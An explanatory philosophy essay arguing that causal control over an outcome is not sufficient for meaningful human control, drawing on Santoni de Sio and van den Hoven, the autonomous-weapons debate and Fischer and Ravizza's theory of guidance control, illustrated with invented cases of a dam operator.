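# Why causal control over an outcome may not be meaningful control when the controller cannot or will not act morally

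## Causal control, meaningful control and moral responsibility

A person has causal control over an outcome when they can intentionally bring it about or prevent it. Anyone with a hand on a tap, for example, has causal control over whether the water runs. Meaningful control is the more demanding kind of control that a person needs to be morally responsible and to guide an activity by moral reasons. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, such as the harm it would do. Writers call meaningful control "meaningful human control" when the thing controlled is an automated system, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that selects targets without an operator.

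Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that someone may make a substantial, deliberate causal contribution to an activity without meaningfully controlling it, for instance because they lack the psychological capacity to respond appropriately to what is happening. They drew on the philosophy of free will and the literature on arms control diplomacy.

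### What it is to control something

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in 1984 by saying that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into any state within B's normal range that A wants B to be in. The definition is limited to B's normal range because a driver controls her car even though she cannot make it fly. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a discussion card for British defence projects, splits the definition into A's intentions about what B is to do and A's ability to make B do it.

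Control in this sense differs from causation, as Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, pointed out with the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A boy who throws a stone causes whatever it breaks, but once the stone has left his hand he can no longer drive it anywhere. A drone pilot on another continent, who has never touched the aircraft, can still turn it round. (The boy answers for the window all the same. He could foresee where the stone would land, and running away before it hits changes nothing.)

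Not every bodily event that affects the world counts as an exercise of control. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), in a genuine action a mental state such as an intention makes the difference to what the body does. Digestion and reflexes also have causes, but we don't explain them by what the person intended.

Control requires some knowledge. If a device's off switch is unlabelled, a user who does not know about the switch cannot control the device, but a user who does can. The defence card takes this point from the ethicist Deane Baker and adds the case of an unmarked dial that turns a thing left or right but does not show how far, which gives "bare control" at most. But this is all knowledge of how to work B, and it need not include any understanding of what B's movements will mean for other people.

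Dennett's definition places no condition on what A wants or why. A driver who wants to run down a cyclist has the same control of the car as a driver who wants to give him room, because each can put the car where they want it. A toddler with the remote has control of the television. A can meet the definition even if learning that the outcome would hurt someone wouldn't change what A wants. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* defines "positive control" in a way that also covers how an agent comes to want something. An agent has positive control if and only if she has the general ability to form and revise her goals, and to act on them, in light of her moral understanding. The murderous driver may well have that ability and not use it, while the toddler has not developed it yet.

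### Blame, excuse and exemption

Moral philosophers care about control mainly because it is linked to responsibility. People generally think it unfair to hold someone responsible for what they could not control, so whether a person is responsible depends largely on what sort of control they had.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that tort liability and strict liability (under which a person must pay for harm even without fault) may require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting people on causal control alone would be unfair, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect that such attributions of responsibility would also be hard to enforce.

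Moral judgement outside the courts is closer to the criminal standard. Blaming someone means holding a wrong they did against them, whether by resenting them, reproaching them or demanding an apology. A host deserves blame if she knows that her guest has a nut allergy and serves him nut cake because she cannot be bothered to find anything else.

An excuse is a fact about the situation that removes or lessens blame. Suppose the bakery left the nuts off the label. The host serves the same cake and the guest falls just as ill, but she is not to blame for her ignorance, so a reasonable guest would not hold the illness against her. The excuse covers only this act, and if she serves him nuts next week, knowing what she now knows, she is as open to blame as anyone.

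An exemption is a fact about an agent that puts them outside ordinary blame. The host's two-year-old insists on giving the allergic guest her nut biscuit. She means to give it to him, and she controls her hand. The guest may take the biscuit away and tell her no, but it would be odd for him to resent her, since she is too young to understand what an allergy is or why another person's illness should matter to her.

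The line between excuse and exemption is not always sharp. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose work Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, list several excusing factors: coercive threats, potent drugs taken through no fault of one's own, phobias, addiction and significant brain lesions. A threat is clearly an excuse, but a lesion that permanently damages someone's judgement looks more like an exemption, because the damage is there in every situation.

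### Older and later compatibilism

Excusing some people assumes that people without an excuse are responsible, which some philosophers doubt. Incompatibilists believe that nobody can be morally responsible for an action that has ordinary causes in genes, brain, upbringing and circumstance. Incompatibilists who are libertarians, in the non-political sense, believe that humans have a special power to make decisions free of such causes. Free will sceptics believe that humans lack this power and are therefore never responsible. Compatibilists disagree with both groups and believe that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation.

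Compatibilists must then say which caused actions a person is responsible for. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise their view, Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and David Hume in the eighteenth held that an action is free, in the only sense that responsibility needs, when it comes from the agent's own desires, intentions, character or values, and unfree when it comes from an external force, meaning physical or psychological coercion. For example, a man who stays at home because he would like to read does so freely, but a prisoner in chains does not stay in his cell freely.

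This comes close to making causal control sufficient for responsibility, and it has trouble with people whose desires are their own but whose reasoning has broken down. Suppose a man has the delusion that his neighbour is poisoning the water, so he saws through the neighbour's pipe. Nobody forces him, he wants to cut the pipe, and he knows how to do it. By the older test he acts freely and is responsible, but most people would say that he is ill. Contemporary compatibilists such as Harry Frankfurt, Dennett, and Fischer and Ravizza conclude that causation by the agent's own mental states is not enough, and they add a capacity for rational control. Dennett's definition of control is therefore not his whole theory of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza call their version guidance control, which means acting from a process that is one's own and moderately responsive to reasons.

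Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt the later kind of compatibilism for a practical reason, without claiming to settle the general debate. If responsibility depended on a power to defy causation that only humans have, then handing any decision to a machine would by itself remove human responsibility for it. If the sceptics were right, there would be no responsibility to preserve. A theory that bases responsibility on responsiveness to reasons allows people to be responsible for what they do through complicated machinery, provided the machinery responds to those reasons in the right way.

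### How "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful control" comes from campaigners. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". The following month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted that promise with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence considered an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a human. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, and that this could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

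Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, replied that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. If setting parameters is enough, every weapon is under human control and the minister's promise rules out none of them. The organisation asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements: the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human takes a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome. One reason it gave is that someone has to make a moral judgement to apply the law. The law forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no formula fixes where "excessive" begins. In Article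 36's view, the authority of such law rests on people who are free to break it and repeatedly choose to comply.

Later writers mostly explained "meaningful" by describing the control it excludes. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), who credit Article 36 with the first use of the phrase, asked readers to imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human fires every shot but has no idea at what. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) based the idea on two premises, that force applied by a machine with no human control is unacceptable, and that a human who presses "fire" without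 clarity or awareness does not supply that control. They acknowledged that the word "meaningful" served mainly to mark a concept that states had yet to define.

This openness probably helped the phrase to spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that states took a substantial interest in it, but not in the calls for a ban, partly because people can understand the idea of human control without technical knowledge. The openness also caused confusion. Speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks", and *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, listed the resulting readings as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over each attack.

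There was also a dispute about how much control to require. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked such awareness since the invention of the catapult, and have never been able to recall a projectile such as a sling stone. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about it only through sensors and computers, but unlike the person watching the light bulb, she makes a judgement and answers for it. Horowitz and Scharre's standard has three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what effective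 control of the weapon requires.

One of their worries was an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible for the choice. They cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots. The phrase "meaningful human control" is now used well beyond weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that in many fields it is now supposed to specify the conditions under which an artificial system is under the right kind of control to avoid situations where no moral agent is responsible.

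The policy papers focus on information, timing, design and accountability. An operator who was well informed, well trained and fully conscious of what he was doing, but who did not care whether civilians died, could satisfy the wording of all three of Horowitz and Scharre's components.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory by extending Fischer and Ravizza's account from one person's mind to a system of people and machines. They state two necessary conditions.

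The tracking condition requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a system that reports whether children are present at a target, the requirement has two halves:

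- if children were present, the system would report them;
- if no children were present, it would not.

A good record is therefore not enough. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition applies to reasons in the same way as to facts. It requires that the system's behaviour would change if the people in charge had a moral reason to change the plan.

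Whether a system meets the tracking condition can depend on its surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists fails the condition on an ordinary street, because the people responsible for the car have good reason to want it to avoid them and it does not reliably do so. On this account, the same car with the same software may arguably meet the condition on a road with separate lanes, where it never encounters them.

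The tracing condition requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it, including that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of its effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, which they regard as the commanders' business. The commanders accept that responsibility, but for lack of training they overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding, even though both exist within the organisation. It would hold if one commander had learned the weapon's limits before she deployed it and knew that she would answer for the result.

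Neither condition guarantees good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends, since the system tracks the relevant human's reasons and those reasons may be wrong.

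## The argument, premise by premise

Policy documents often ask for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person has some place in the process by which a system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that this amounts to control. The person may be able to change some parts of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may have too little information or too few options to make a real difference, like Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, describe a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike. The pilot is partly uncertain about the target, so he relies heavily on a system's recommendation, and he may have no way to find out how the system arrived at it.

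After discussing people who lack either power or information, the 2018 paper turns to people who have real causal power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that making a substantive causal contribution through one's intentional actions "might not be a sufficient condition for meaningful control either". They mention people who lack the psychological capacity for such control, and people who are not in a position to appreciate what the system can really do. They are firmer later, when they compare a system that fails the tracking condition to a person acting under potent drugs, a phobia or a neurological disorder. Such behaviour, they say, is clearly under the causal control of a human mind, but not under the rational control that responsibility needs.

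A third passage adds motivation. As they define it, the tracing condition requires only understanding, but when they explain its purpose, they also require that someone "capable and motivated" always be involved to step in before "unwanted outcomes" happen. Similarly, they say that designers of driver assistance have to find out when drivers are in practice "able and motivated" to do their part. They do not argue separately for requiring motivation, although someone can be capable without being motivated.

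### The argument in three steps

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not number their premises, but the passages support this argument:

1. A person has meaningful control over an activity only if they are able to direct it by the moral reasons present in the situation. (On a stronger version, they must also be disposed to do so.)
2. Someone can have intentional causal control over an outcome without that ability (or without that disposition).
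3. So intentional causal control over an outcome is not sufficient for meaningful control.

The argument is valid, which means its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Let M stand for meaningful control, C for intentional causal control and A for the ability to direct an activity by moral reasons. The box below means "in every possible case" and the diamond means "in at least one possible case".

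$$\Box(M \rightarrow A), \quad \Diamond(C \wedge \neg A) \quad \therefore \quad \Diamond(C \wedge \neg M)$$

Someone could have C without A. By premise 1, anyone who has M also has A, so this person lacks M and therefore has C without M. The same reasoning shows that playing a tune isn't enough for reading music, because reading music requires knowing the notation, and some people can play perfectly by ear without knowing it.

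The letter A must mean the same thing in both premises. If premise 2 is supported only by examples of people who can't respond to moral reasons, such as toddlers, the argument doesn't show that an able adult who doesn't care lacks meaningful control. That conclusion needs the stronger version of both premises.

Premise 2 needs only one possible case, and cases are easy to find. A toddler who hands a nut biscuit to an allergic guest does so intentionally and controls her hand. A deluded man who saws through his neighbour's pipe knows how to cut a pipe. For the stronger version, anyone who deliberately does wrong without a second thought is an example. The dispute is therefore over premise 1. More cases won't settle it, because people who disagree about what meaningful control requires will describe the same case differently.

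The conclusion is only that causal control isn't sufficient for meaningful control. Some writers add that direct causal control isn't necessary either. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that meaningful human control depends on a rational relation between a system and people's reasons, and that nobody has to act on the system directly. An engineer who wrote a car's software, or an official who regulated it, may share in controlling the car years later if the car reliably behaves in line with their reasons.

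### How much premise 1 demands

At its weakest, premise 1 asks only for a grasp of the facts. A person must know enough about the situation and the machinery to see what their action will do. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experimental study of human oversight, follows this pattern when it states that moral responsibility typically requires a causal condition and an epistemic one, meaning a condition about knowledge. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants who had one. (This is evidence of how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.)

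A middle version also requires the ability to respond to moral reasons. The person must be able to see that an action's harm to others counts against it, and to hold back for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control is an example. Philosophers disagree about how to test for this ability, but the argument requires only that some people plainly lack it.

The strongest version adds moral motivation, so that the person must also be moved to do what morality requires.

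Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, separate most of these elements. They asked when a person who oversees a high-risk AI system is effective, assuming that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they arrived at four conditions:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation they have to decide in;
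- self-control: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. Suppose a racist oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has causal power, knowledge and self-control, so he is responsible for what he does, but his intentions make him ineffective as an overseer.

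It is less clear where understanding moral reasons fits in Sterz and colleagues' account. They allow that epistemic access may in some cases include knowledge of norms. They also say that by self-control they mean guidance control, yet a person could meet their definition of self-control, by deciding and following through, with no idea why harming people matters. Their account of responsibility could therefore fit either the weakest or the middle version of premise 1.

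*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead counts willingness as part of an overseer's capacity to intervene, along with authority, skill and awareness of the situation. Willingness here covers a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. This grouping makes sense for an employer who only needs to know whether the overseer will step in, but it is less useful for the argument, which depends on the difference between being unable and being unwilling.

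### An illustration: the dam operator

In an invented example, an operator works alone in the control room of a dam. A lever raises and lowers a gate, and when the gate is up, water runs down a channel and floods a campsite. A screen shows him the campsite, and he can sound a siren there to tell people to leave. He is scheduled to release water at eight in the evening.

Suppose first that he is competent and caring. He sees tents on the screen, sounds the siren, waits until the last camper has gone and then raises the gate. If the site had been empty, he would have raised it at once, and if someone had been slow to leave, he would have waited longer. His behaviour varies with the moral reasons, so he has meaningful control under every version of premise 1.

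Now suppose the gate is already up when the operator notices a family on the screen and freezes in panic. He knows he should lower the gate and wants to, but he can't move his hand. While the panic lasts, he can't stop the water through any intentional action, even though the equipment would let him. He has therefore lost causal control as well, and his case does not support premise 2. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, distinguishes "hot" control, which an agent has when fears or urges interfere with what they intend, from "cold" control, which an agent has without such interference. The panicking operator has cold control of the gate but very little hot control.

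Next, imagine an operator who cannot see why lives matter. He understands the facts as well as anyone, including how the campers will drown, but nothing anyone could tell him would make him treat their deaths as a reason to wait. He raises the gate at eight. He has causal control over the flood, since he causes it on purpose and could prevent it by leaving the lever alone, but he cannot respond to the moral reasons. This case establishes premise 2 on the middle version.

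An indifferent operator understands why it is wrong to drown people and can act on that understanding. Last summer he held back a release for the sake of strangers. Tonight he wants to get home for a match on television, so he raises the gate. He has meaningful control under the weakest and middle versions of premise 1, but not under the strongest.

An operator under pressure from a superior is harder to classify. He cares about the campers and wants to wait, but his manager calls and tells him to raise the gate now or lose his job, and he gives in. He could have refused, so he passes the weakest and middle versions, though the threat may lessen the blame. Whether he passes the strongest version depends on whether it requires only a moral motive or one strong enough to decide what he does. With a graver threat, the blame may shift to whoever makes it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite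 the philosopher Frances Kamm on a well-known case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says that all the prisoners will be shot if he refuses. Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, because he created the choice.

Finally, the operator may be misinformed about the gate. The dam has a second gate, which empties into a dry gully, and someone has swapped the labels on the two levers. He sees the tents, chooses the lever marked for the gully and floods the campsite. He intentionally raised a gate, but he did not intentionally flood anyone, and he could not have set out to prevent a flood he did not know he was causing. He fails even the weakest version of premise 1, although he is as caring as the first operator.

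A person who knows about a fault in their equipment can still have control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew that knows this can still work out the fuel level, but a new crew that hasn't been told can't. Similarly, a colleague who had learned about the swapped labels would have full control of the dam.

The reason the operator doesn't know also matters. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports what experts said about robot operators who are unaware that a situation is morally sensitive. All the participants thought the reason for the unawareness was very important in deciding how much meaningful control there was. One said there would be none if the operator had no means of becoming aware. Another asked whether responsibility would then pass to the designer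 or leave a gap. An operator who threw away a memo about the labels is in a worse moral position than one who never received it, even though both believe the same thing when they pull the lever.

### Bad luck and deviant causal chains

The caring operator may also drown someone. Suppose he empties the campsite and raises the gate, and then a camper returns unseen for a forgotten phone. This is bad luck, because on nearly every similar evening the same precautions would have kept everyone safe.

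Shepherd offers a way to measure how far an outcome depends on control and how far on luck. An agent's degree of control is how often they would succeed in carrying out an intention across a large set of circumstances, which may vary in details such as the agent's tiredness or surroundings. If a darts player would hit the bullseye in 11 cases out of 100, his degree of control is 0.11. If he would land within an inch of it in 46 cases, it is 0.46 by that looser standard. Shepherd distinguishes control from mere causal power with the example of Frankie, a hopeless baseball batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie had the power to do it in those exact circumstances, but he would fail in almost any others, so the home run was not an exercise of control.

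Unlike Frankie, the blind operator will succeed on practically any evening if he intends to raise the gate at eight. His control is close to perfect by Shepherd's measure, because that measure compares what he does with what he intends, and the two match.

A deviant causal chain is a different kind of failure, in which a person's desire or intention causes what they wanted, but by a route that bypasses their control. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire caused the other man's fall, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

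Shepherd calls this basic deviance, because the route goes wrong between the mental state and the behaviour. In consequential deviance, it goes wrong after the behaviour. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone he intends to kill and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death.

Similarly, a dam operator who hated campers might be so shaken by the thought of drowning them that his arm jerked against the lever. He would lack causal control at that moment, so his case would not support premise 2. The blind operator's intention, by contrast, leads him to move the lever and release the water in the normal way. Shepherd counts behaviour as free of deviance if the agent does about as well as they normally would in similar circumstances, and does so through the same causal pathways as their normal successes. The blind operator meets both requirements.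 The problem in his case arises earlier, when he forms an intention that no moral reason could have changed, so solving the problem of deviant chains would not affect the argument.

### Is acting on one's own desires enough?

Someone who favours the older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume could reject premise 1. On this view, a person has control if he does what he wants, nobody forces him, and he would have acted differently if he had wanted something different. The blind operator meets all three conditions.

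Davidson's climber is a problem for the simplest form of the objection, since his own desire loosened his hold, yet he controlled nothing. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) thinks such cases count against any theory that explains action by its mental causes. He recommends starting from the intuition that control is what makes something an action, and takes up Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance as an alternative. But the objector can reply that the desire has to cause the behaviour in the normal way, as it does when the blind operator pulls the lever at the dam.

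The cases of the toddler and the deluded man answer the objection better, because their own desires cause their behaviour in the normal way and it would still be unfair to blame them. The objector must either call the blame fair or claim that the toddler's and the man's desires were not really their own. The second claim is hard to believe of a two-year-old who wants to share a biscuit.

This answer doesn't apply to the indifferent operator, who is neither a child nor deluded. One can agree that control requires the ability to respond to moral reasons and still think that an adult who has this ability but acts on selfish desires has full control.

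### Does the argument merely redefine "control"?

Premise 1 can look like a trick with words. Dennett's definition and Shepherd's measure both make control relative to what the agent wants or intends. If philosophers define "meaningful control" to include sensitivity to moral reasons, then ordinary control falls short of it by definition, and we learn nothing about ordinary control.

The complaint is unfair because the phrase already has an established use. People use it for the control a person needs in order to be morally responsible for an activity and to guide it by moral reasons. As a claim about responsibility, premise 1 could be false. It would be false if a person with causal power and a grasp of the facts were fully to blame for the harm they did, whether or not they could understand moral reasons. The blind operator would then be responsible for the drownings. As a claim about guidance,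 the middle version is close to a truism, since nobody can guide an activity by reasons they cannot recognise or act on. That does not make it a bad premise, but critics can still ask why anyone needs control of that kind.

This use of the word predates the weapons debate. Fischer and Ravizza published their account of guidance control in 1998, fifteen years before Article 36 asked for meaningful human control. Shepherd remarks that philosophers usually define some qualified form of control, such as guidance control or rational control, and rarely define control itself. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* includes moral understanding in its definition of "positive control". It pairs this with "negative control", which an agent has when nobody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily with how she forms her goals.

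The objection has more force against the strongest version. If meaningful control requires moral motivation, then saying that the indifferent operator lacks it comes close to saying that he controls the gate and behaves badly. Sterz and colleagues avoid this difficulty as far as responsibility is concerned, because they make fitting intentions a condition of effectiveness only. (They also treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms when they write about oversight, so in their vocabulary the racist overseer does not exercise meaningful oversight, although he is responsible.)

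Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. They hold that even a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both of their conditions. This is hard to reconcile with a requirement of moral motivation. The two are consistent only if the "unwanted outcomes" that people must be motivated to prevent are outcomes those people themselves do not want.

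## The capacity to recognise reasons and act on them

On the middle version of premise 1, a person has meaningful control only if they can respond to moral reasons. It can be hard to tell whether someone who did not respond was able to. A man who stands on the bank while a child drowns may be selfish, or he may fear water so much that nothing could have made him go in, and a passer-by would see no difference. Fischer and Ravizza try to explain the difference with their theory of guidance control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

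The capacity to recognise reasons and act on them can be divided into two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise the reasons for and against an action, and reactivity is the ability to choose and act in line with those reasons. A person can have one without the other. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who recalled lying in bed during a depression, unable to get up and shower, and weeping because his inability seemed so idiotic to him. He clearly saw that he had reason to get up, but he could not act on it.

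Guidance control requires both abilities. It also requires that the process by which the person decides be their own.

### The process that leads to the action

Fischer and Ravizza avoid the obvious test of whether someone was able to respond to a reason, which is to ask whether they could have done otherwise. They avoid it because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In Coates and Swenson's version, two people commit murder from exactly the same thoughts and motives. Unknown to one of them, a neuroscientist is ready to make her go through with it if she shows any sign of changing her mind. She never does, so he never intervenes. Only the other murderer could have done otherwise, but the two seem equally to blame.

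Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls real access to alternatives "regulative control" and argues that responsibility does not require it. The murderer has guidance control without regulative control. Some other compatibilists instead hold that people would still be free to do otherwise even if all their actions had complete causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

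Guidance control depends on the process that actually led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the "mechanism". In the murderer's case, this is ordinary practical reasoning. To find out how responsive it is to reasons, they imagine the same process operating in other situations where there is good reason to act differently. They exclude the situation in which the neuroscientist steps in, because there his device, rather than her reasoning, produces the murder.

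Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the person need not be able to bring about any of the imagined situations, which only show what the actual process is like. Similarly, a glass in a locked museum case is fragile because it would break if it fell, even if nobody can reach it to drop it.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

How well must the process respond? Fischer and Ravizza consider three standards, and each of them holds the process fixed:

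- strong responsiveness: if there had been a sufficient reason to do something else, the agent would have recognised it and acted on it;
- weak responsiveness: there is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do something else and acts on it;
- moderate responsiveness: the agent would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do something else.

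The strong standard demands too much. It implies that nobody could be responsible for acting against a sufficient reason, because doing so is itself a failure to respond to that reason. That would excuse most wrongdoing, including all wrongdoing by people who know better.

The weak standard is too easy to meet, because a single sensible response may be a fluke. Coates and Swenson adapt an example from the book, in which a man called Eric would count a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket to the Super Bowl. He would see no such reason in a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000, so he doesn't understand why the price matters.

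Fischer and Ravizza adopt the standard of moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. Regular receptivity means that the agent recognises reasons in a pattern that would make sense to an outsider who knew the agent's values and beliefs. Weak reactivity requires only that the agent act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, and that reason need not be moral.

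Suppose the dam operator raises the gate on an evening when the campsite is empty. Tents on the site would have given him a sufficient reason to wait. The table shows four ways he might be disposed to behave if tents had been there. The situation with one tent is the most like the real evening, so what he would do in it determines whether he meets the strong standard.

| Disposition | One tent | Ten tents | A hundred tents | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
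|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | sees the reason, waits | sees the reason, waits | sees the reason, waits | yes | yes | yes |
| Callous | sees the reason, releases | sees the reason, releases | sees the reason, waits | no | yes | yes |
| Erratic | sees no reason, releases | sees the reason, waits | sees no reason, releases | no | yes | no |
| Unstoppable | sees the reason, releases | sees the reason, releases | sees the reason, releases | no | no | no |

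The moderate standard is meant to catch people like the callous operator. If he floods a single tent, he can't plead that he was unable to respond to reasons, since he knew why he should wait and would have waited if more people had been there. The erratic operator is like Eric. A hundred tents are a stronger reason to wait than ten, and someone who doesn't see this has not understood why tents matter. The unstoppable operator understands everything, but we can suppose that no reason, in any situation, would stop him from pulling the lever.

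An operator who cannot see why lives matter also fails the moderate standard because he recognises no moral reasons, even if he responds sensibly to his wages and working hours.

### Why one reaction is supposed to be enough

Fischer and Ravizza require a whole pattern of recognising reasons but only one reaction to them. They justify this difference by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a person acting on a certain process can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they can react to any.

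Receptivity can vary from one reason to another, because reasons differ in content. Someone may understand prices well and have no idea why a promise should bind them. But once a person has judged a reason to be sufficient, the remaining step is always to act on that judgement. The callous operator takes this step when he waits because of a hundred tents. So if he also judges that one tent is reason enough to wait, and goes ahead anyway, he is not using a capacity he has.

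This is convincing when the only obstacle is selfishness. It is less convincing when the obstacle is fear or compulsion, because these vary in strength. A person who can overcome a fear when offered an enormous incentive may be unable to overcome it for a modest one, even if they judge both incentives to be sufficient. Fischer later conceded that the claim is "not entirely uncontentious", and that an agent who can react to any reason may find it very difficult in a particular situation.

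### Drugs, brain lesions and phobias

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that drugs, a lesion or a phobia can leave a person with causal but not rational control, either by bypassing the person's decision process or by making it too unresponsive to moral reasons.

Potent drugs provide a fairly clear example. Suppose someone slips a drug into a man's drink, and it fills him with such rage that he punches the person next to him. He picks his target, aims and connects, so he has causal control over the punch. But if the drug is strong enough, he would have thrown the punch even if the person had been holding a baby. (If he took the drug knowing what it would do, he may have to answer for that choice.)

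A brain lesion can do the same thing permanently. A woman whose lesion has left her unable to hold back remarks may know that what she is about to say will hurt a grieving friend, say it anyway, and be horrified. She has lost her reactivity to reasons, though her receptivity to them is intact. A different lesion might spare her self-restraint but stop her noticing that her friend is upset, which would be a loss of receptivity.

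Phobias are harder to classify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a man with agoraphobia, an extreme fear of going out, who does not step into the street to help someone he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but his fear makes it extremely difficult.

Whether he has causal control depends on what the fear prevents. If it stops him from deciding to go, but his legs would carry him if he did decide, he has causal control over whether he leaves the house but lacks rational control. If he decides to go but can't make himself cross the doorstep, he has lost causal control as well, like the panicking dam operator.

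### Mele's agoraphobe

The philosopher Alfred Mele used the example of Fred, an agoraphobe, to argue that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy. Fred has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's pleas and incentives. He is not responsible for his agoraphobia, which keeps him at home on the day of his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of raging fires than of going out. If his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding.

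The theory requires only one possible situation in which Fred acts on a sufficient reason to leave, and this is one. It therefore implies that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding. Mele thinks this is wrong, since it would take something as frightening as a fire to get Fred to leave, or even to decide to leave.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible on their theory, but deny that he is therefore to blame. In their sense, a responsible person is a candidate for praise, blame and similar reactions, and people are responsible for many morally neutral acts that nobody would praise or blame. Blame is a separate judgement, and they are not inclined to blame Fred. They still want to distinguish him from someone with a literally irresistible urge, and from someone whose movements another person directs by stimulating their brain, because those people have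 no control at all. They also suggest that a theory of blame could take into account how drastic an incentive a person needs.

The reply avoids an unfair verdict on Fred, but it makes guidance control less useful as an account of meaningful control, which is supposed to help settle whether blame is fair. If Fred has guidance control and it would still be unfair to blame him, we need to know more than whether someone has guidance control to settle that question.

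It also reveals a disagreement with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who use their agoraphobic to illustrate a lack of responsiveness. They say only that his fear makes helping extremely difficult, so he passes Fischer and Ravizza's test if a fire would drive him into the street. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the test as requiring that the agent can act on strong reasons in "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", which is much stricter than requiring this in one possible situation. Their version gives the more plausible verdict on Fred, though they do not say how broad the range must be.

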